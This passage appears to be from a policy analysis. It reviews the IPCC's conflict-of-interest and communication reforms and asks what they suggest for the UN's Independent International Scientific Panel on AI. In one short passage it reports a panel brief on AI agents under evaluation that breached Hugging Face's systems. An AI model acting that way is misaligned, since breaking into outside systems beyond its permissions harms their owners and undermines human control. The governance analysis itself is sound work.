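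The policy, which the IPCC (2011) published with the Kampala procedures, covers all Bureau members, Coordinating Lead Authors, Lead Authors, Review Editors and the professional staff of the support units. It does not cover Contributing Authors, outside reviewers or government delegates. Those covered must disclose current interests that are significant and relevant, such as jobs, consulting work, investments, patents, research funding from companies and seats on the boards of campaign groups. They do not have to disclose past interests or hypothetical future ones, such as a job they are only thinking of applying for, but a pending job application counts as a current interest.

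The drafters had looked at the rules that international organisations apply to salaried staff and thought them unsuitable for volunteers, according to a paper the IPCC has since posted online (2018). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *33rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-33)* (2011) shows that governments then argued at length over the details. They could not agree on whether to mention "family", and settled on people with a "relevant shared interest". They also removed a line that would have made scientists disclose their work for government delegations, because some countries have few experts and need the same people for both jobs. The policy only urges authors to avoid approving their own text on behalf of a government.

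The process works as follows:

1. Nominees for the Bureau send a disclosure form to the Secretariat. Authors, Review Editors and staff send theirs to the Working Group.
2. A Conflict of Interest Committee examines the Bureau nominees, and each Working Group's Bureau examines its own authors.
3. If there is a conflict, the person can resolve it, for example by selling shares or withdrawing from certain discussions.
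4. A Bureau nominee with a conflict that cannot be resolved is not eligible for election. An author may stay in exceptional cases if the contribution is unique and the conflict manageable, but the Conflict of Interest Committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons.

The Conflict of Interest Committee consists of the elected members of the Executive Committee and two legal experts, from UNEP and WMO. In 2011, thirteen of its fifteen members were IPCC leaders. They withdraw from their own cases but judge those of close colleagues, and appeals go to the Bureau, to which all thirteen also belong. Shapiro's committee had suggested giving the task to a senior individual such as the Executive Director. The leaders ended up supervising one another because governments had refused to create that post or to admit outsiders to the Executive Committee.

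### How the policy has worked

The IPCC (2016) reported in its own review of the policy that by March 2013 the Conflict of Interest Committee had examined all 45 forms from members of the Bureau and the inventory task force and found no conflict. But the form had only three questions, and many people just ticked "No" for all three. Candidates submitted 87 forms before the 2015 elections. Committee members complained about the bare answers, and in some cases they had to check candidates' CVs instead. The report acknowledged "uneasiness with the system".

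The most difficult cases concerned governments rather than money. The Conflict of Interest Committee found that one Co-chair had no conflict, but advised her to keep her distance from UN climate negotiations on topics she handled for the IPCC. It also had the Secretariat seat Executive Committee members away from their national delegations when governments approve reports. In 2015 Lee, the Conflict of Interest Committee's chair, had to step aside because he was a candidate for IPCC Chair and would have reviewed his rivals' forms.

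In the version of the policy that the IPCC (2024) adopted at Sofia, the form has nine headings. The first includes positions with other climate bodies, among them the UN climate convention, which restores part of what governments removed in 2011. A Working Group must now evaluate an author's form before that author starts work. The policy no longer mentions the group of three outside experts that used to advise on difficult questions. The forms remain confidential, and the Secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment ends. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether "no conflict" was the right answer, unless the IPCC uses the exception for authors and has to explain why.

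### The Greenpeace dispute

The IPCC's special report on renewable energy was an early test of its conflict-of-interest policy. Governments approved the report in Abu Dhabi a few days before they adopted the policy there. The press release opened with the claim that renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by mid-century, a figure from the most ambitious of four scenarios that the report examined in depth. Sven Teske, who helped create that scenario, worked for Greenpeace and was a Lead Author of the chapter that assessed it. In June 2011 the blogger Steve McIntyre and the environmental writer Mark Lynas objected strongly.

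Ottmar Edenhofer, a Co-chair of Working Group III, replied that the IPCC deliberately puts people with different views on its author teams, and that the scenario was one of 164 in the report. This was the IPCC's usual defence. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that when critics complained about an author from an environmental group, the IPCC could often point to another on the same team with links to industry.

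Under the new policy, Teske would have had to disclose his job. His enthusiasm for renewable energy would count as a view, not a conflict of interest. It is less clear whether the job itself created a conflict, because the policy gives two tests. One includes an unfair advantage for "any person or organization", and a campaign group surely benefits when its own scenario makes a UN headline. The other requires a direct and material gain for the individual, which is much harder to show. A Working Group Bureau could reasonably have let him stay.

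The more serious objection is that he helped assess his own work, and balance does not really answer it. The InterAcademy Council committee had suggested that the IPCC consider how far authors would be reviewing their own research or their employer's, but the policy contains no such test. A strict ban would be foolish, since the people who know a subject best have usually written much of the literature on it. But the IPCC could ask authors to let colleagues assess any scenarios they produced themselves. The Kampala procedures already list withdrawing from a discussion as a way to resolve a conflict.

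### Who speaks for the IPCC

Leading the press release with the most ambitious scenario was a decision about communication, and Teske's job does not explain it. The committee had seen the risk and suggested that governments might approve the text of press releases when they finalise a summary.

Respondents to the committee's questionnaire complained mainly, on communication, that the IPCC reacted slowly to reports of errors and that its leaders sometimes seemed to argue for particular policies. The IPCC's mandate is to be "policy relevant" without being "policy prescriptive". A spokesperson may say how fast emissions must fall to keep warming below two degrees, but saying that governments should choose that target, or reach it with a carbon tax, would be advocacy. The committee concluded, without naming anyone, that IPCC leaders had not always observed this distinction. It also warned that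 even an opinion offered as personal can be mistaken for the IPCC's position.

The IPCC already had a communications strategy, which a consulting firm had written in 2005. It gave guidance on answering the media, authorising several spokespeople and keeping messages within the bounds of the IPCC's reports. The committee's new recommendation included much of the same guidance and added a rapid-response plan, media training and a senior press officer.

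The guidance adopted at Abu Dhabi requires communication to be objective, to draw on IPCC reports and to avoid prescribing policy. It also covers how to choose spokespeople and respond to errors. Governments asked the Secretariat for a crisis contingency plan and for ways to measure whether communication was working. They were more cautious about openness. Chris Field described a plan to let a few journalists attend an expert meeting on geoengineering, provided they did not identify speakers. The United States and Austria warned of the risks, and the Panel took no decision. The full strategy followed at Geneva in 2012, and the Panel revised it in 2016, according to the IPCC.

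Rules of this kind can settle who may speak and how quickly, but they are less helpful for choosing which of many accurate findings to put first. The renewable energy press release went wrong in that choice.

### Did the reforms go far enough?

Inside Climate News reported that Pielke called the review "excellent" and "thoughtful" but said Pachauri had to leave if its recommendations were to mean anything. This reads too much into one recommendation, because the committee proposed a rule for the position and made no finding against Pachauri himself.

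After the Busan meeting, the economist Richard Tol complained that Field had written to reassure the authors without telling them what governments had decided, and called the outcome "another farce in climate land". Pielke, who published Tol's comments on his blog, wanted a simple list of the IPCC's response to each recommendation, with reasons for any it rejected. He thought the institution would remain "deeply troubled" without one.

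Both men were judging a process that had barely begun. The IPCC later published a summary of its decisions by subject, but gave few reasons there. It cited "UN practice" as its reason for refusing an elected director and did not mention that the committee had wanted independent members on the Executive Committee.

IPCC leaders were more positive. Pachauri said in 2012 that the latest changes "further strengthen IPCC operations". After the Abu Dhabi meeting, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's analysts took a middle position. They saw the Executive Committee as largely the old team with more transparency and clearer accountability, and reported that some participants thought the whole exercise was an overreaction to a few mistakes.

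Governments accepted nearly every reform that gave the IPCC's existing leaders clearer duties, but rejected or weakened those that would have added someone independent to the leadership. Critics were wrong to expect no reform, but they had reason to doubt that the IPCC would admit outsiders. Fifteen years later, this has hardly changed. The IPCC's Bureau has grown from 31 to 34 members, and all members of the Executive Committee still come from the Bureau.

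## What the review offers to a scientific panel on AI

In October 2023, a group including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an international panel on AI safety modelled on the IPCC. The next month, governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led its 96 experts, who included advisers from 30 countries (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members committed to creating a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly established it without a vote on 26 August 2025 as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel).

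The debate over whether to copy the IPCC has made little use of the 2010 review, a detailed account of what went wrong there. Bommasani mentions the review in one sentence, as a sign of the IPCC's credibility, and uses none of its findings. Two later articles compare the UN AI panel with the IPCC without mentioning the review: *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) and *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations).

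### How the UN AI panel works

*Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the UN General Assembly's founding resolution for the panel, is only four pages long. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints. The criteria are expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. At most two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two Co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The first Co-chairs are Bengio, from Canada, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

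Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The resolution leaves open who judges these disclosures, whether the public can read them, and what happens when someone has a conflict of interest.

The panel's mandate excludes military AI. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add shorter thematic briefs. It presents the annual report at a new UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution gives governments no vote on the text of the reports. It lets the panel consult outside experts informally but includes no procedure for outside review of drafts or for correcting errors.

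Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He says governments settled for a vague resolution because they could not agree on fuller rules. The UN AI panel has to write its own procedures while also writing its reports, whereas governments set the procedures for the IPCC.

### The first report and the first brief

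The panel's members took up their posts in February 2026, first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The panel calls the report's content a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Tucker and colleagues misquote this as "no member endorses every point", which is a stronger statement. But their objection is fair, because the panel says its mandate includes documenting disagreements, and a reader cannot tell which points the members disagreed about.

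Neither the introduction nor the account of the panel's working process defines a scale for confidence or likelihood. The panel mostly expresses uncertainty in ordinary words such as "may" and "could". It lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for the whole economy, and how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic.

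The passage on jobs shows what a scale might add. The panel cites one study in which employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and another that found almost no effect in Denmark. It treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the results could also differ because the studies used different methods or covered different workers. Later in the report, the panel says that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about the labour market. Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, the panel would have had to rate the evidence and agreement for its claim about institutions. With two conflicting studies, it would probably have written "limited evidence, low agreement", and readers would have seen that the inference was tentative.

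The first thematic brief followed on 21 September and examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel announced it in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), and published the brief as an "advance unedited version". According to the release, the brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats that uncertainty as a reason to expect that AI will stay controllable. This is a sensible way to write about a single event, for which a probability would mean little. The panel was less careful in the release, where it stated that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" without indicating how sure it was.

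### The panel's rules and the committee's concerns

Tucker and colleagues compare the UN AI panel's handling of conflicts of interest with the IPCC's. The other comparisons in the table are inferences from the founding resolution and the 2010 review.

| Concern | What the committee wanted in 2010 | What the UN AI panel has | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Stronger Review Editors, and perhaps an outside body to oversee them | Permission to consult experts informally | Inference |
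| Conflicts of interest | A rigorous policy | Compulsory disclosure, but no published declarations | Tucker and colleagues |
| Selection | Formal criteria for choosing authors | An open call with published criteria | Inference |
| Errors | A rapid and clear public response | No procedure in the resolution | Inference |
| Spokespeople | Rules on who speaks and how far they may go | Co-chairs brief the Assembly; no rules on public statements in the resolution | Inference |

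On selection, the UN AI panel starts ahead of where the IPCC was in 2010.

Conflicts of interest are a harder problem for AI than for climate. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for a large American technology company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A salary from an AI developer is surely the kind of financial interest that the review committee thought could not be offset by balancing the membership. The limit of two members per affiliation restricts any one company's influence but not the industry's.

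Tucker and colleagues found that the UN AI panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and that it publishes no declarations of interests by members. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. By comparison, they note, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its declarations confidential. They want the UN AI panel to publish declarations and set up a standing committee with rules for when members must step aside. The committee and its rules matter more, because publishing interests does little if nobody has to act on them.

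Members of the UN AI panel also assess their own work, as IPCC authors do. The central idea of the panel's report is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is in or wait until it may be too late. Its cited source for this idea is the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. Someone other than Bengio should decide how much weight that source deserves, though citing it is not improper.

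The lack of outside review has already had small consequences. The preliminary report cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave schoolchildren laptops, as evidence that AI tools help in class when teachers are well prepared. Its source for the claim that synthetic media make it harder to tell real content from generated content is a paper on how much code-writing models memorise their training data. Both claims are plausible, and the most likely explanation for the mismatched sources is a muddled reference list. A reviewer who looked up the sources would have noticed in minutes. An unchecked source also contributed to the problems with the glacier paragraph.

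Outside reviewers might also have raised larger objections before publication. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, although the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. In a submission on the panel's design, the AI Policy Lab (2025), the Swedish research group to which Tucker and his co-authors belong, had proposed a Scientific Advisory Board for oversight and peer review. The board resembles the outside body that the InterAcademy Council committee considered for the IPCC, and would be easier to set up for a panel with no established procedures to defend.

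Who speaks for the panel is also unsettled. Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the July report at a United Nations briefing, with the two Co-chairs joining by video. The press contacts for the September brief work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the panel's secretariat and has its own policy mandate. The panel says the secretariat does not direct its scientific work, but readers may still find it hard to separate the scientists' findings from the UN's wishes, especially where the report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers. The report also states that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is advocacy by the committee's standard, even if the advice is reasonable.

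### Should governments approve the text?

In the negotiations over the panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to it and a larger role in nominating experts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke, who had negotiated for the developing countries, thinks close government involvement can make a panel lose its scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers.

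The most detailed case for government involvement came from Oxford before the resolution passed. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a council of 40 states elected by the General Assembly. Experts without current ties to industry or government would write the annual report. Any council member could then add a footnote of dissent. Changing the text would require a two-thirds majority, as would approving the final report. Morse, Trager and Lall expected governments that had supported a report to publicise it and act on it.

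The Oxford proposal's two-thirds vote would be quicker than the IPCC's line-by-line approval, because no single country could hold up the report. Footnotes would also show who disagreed and about what. But 27 governments could rewrite a scientific finding, and 14 could block the whole report. The proposal describes the vote as a way to overrule the experts, so it would remove the scientists' veto, which makes government approval at the IPCC tolerable to many scientists.

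Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem", and in July they could not tell whether the UN AI panel faced anything similar. The September press release partly answers this by stating that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval".

Bommasani wants to keep the work further from politics. He thinks the AI summits are unsuitable for building scientific consensus because their purpose changes with governments. US Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke at one in 2023 about the full range of AI risks, and in 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. Bommasani would have NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, set up a working group, a track for policy papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. But NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, as he acknowledges,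 and its conflict-of-interest rules were made for reviewing papers. The proposal would reduce pressure from governments but increase exposure to industry. He also credits the IPCC with winning governments' support by involving them, which a conference would struggle to match.

The 2010 review does not settle the dispute, but the glacier affair suggests a compromise. After India's written comments, the authors dropped the 2035 claim from the draft summary without a vote. The UN AI panel could invite written comments from governments and publish them with its answers, while keeping the final say over the text. Governments would probably be less committed to the text than if they had approved it, since a minister can more easily disown a text that the government never agreed to.

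Even without a vote, the panel is subject to political pressure. The General Assembly appoints the panel's members, three governments help fund it, and the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during the session that begins in September 2027.

### Where the comparison with climate fails

An IPCC assessment now takes six to seven years, and an AI assessment on that schedule would describe systems that nobody used any more. According to the preliminary report, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

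A yearly report, however, leaves little time for the IPCC's checks. The committee already worried about the burden on the IPCC's volunteers, and the UN AI panel has only 40 members, who have other jobs. The panel's best option may be the committee's remedy for overload, which is to have authors answer only the most significant criticisms in detail. They could do that within a few weeks.

Morse and colleagues proposed another way to save time, in which working groups would publish a report and a six-month update, and the annual report would draw on both. The UN AI panel has chosen something closer to the continuously updated online assessments that the committee discussed in 2010. It plans to revise the preliminary report through the year and issue briefs on urgent subjects, with the next annual report due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Frequent revision makes errors easier to fix, but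 readers also need a dated record of each change, or a government could cite a finding that the panel has since withdrawn. The briefs need particular care because they cover subjects where the evidence is newest and, as Oweke points out, they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

The other difference is that private companies hold much of the evidence about AI. In the emails affair, critics could file freedom-of-information requests for the researchers' data, but freedom-of-information laws mostly don't cover AI companies. In 2025 private companies produced 91% of notable AI models, according to the preliminary report, and government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. The UN AI panel has a mandate to assess existing research but no power to demand data.

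The panel therefore relies on the companies it is assessing. Tucker and colleagues object that it criticises developers for testing their own systems, then uses evidence from developers without explaining how it corrects for the source. For example, the panel states that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Its only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so the figure presumably describes Google alone.

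Banning companies' accounts of their own products would be a mistake, for the same reason that the committee refused to ban grey literature. The committee chose to label grey literature instead, and labelling would also suit AI well. The UN AI panel could mark every finding that rests on a company's account of its own product, because whether a system's developer also tested it matters more here than whether a paper has passed peer review.

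An AI panel faces a similar choice about company scientists. The committee suggested companies as one source of independent members for the IPCC's Executive Committee, which made sense when most companies were outsiders to climate research. In AI, the people who know the most about the leading systems often work for the companies that develop them. Morse and colleagues would keep company scientists off the main expert committee but allow up to three in each working group of 15 to 20. They would also set up an industry council that meets at least three times a year. They argue that companies may share more in regular meetings, but the companies would still decide what to share.
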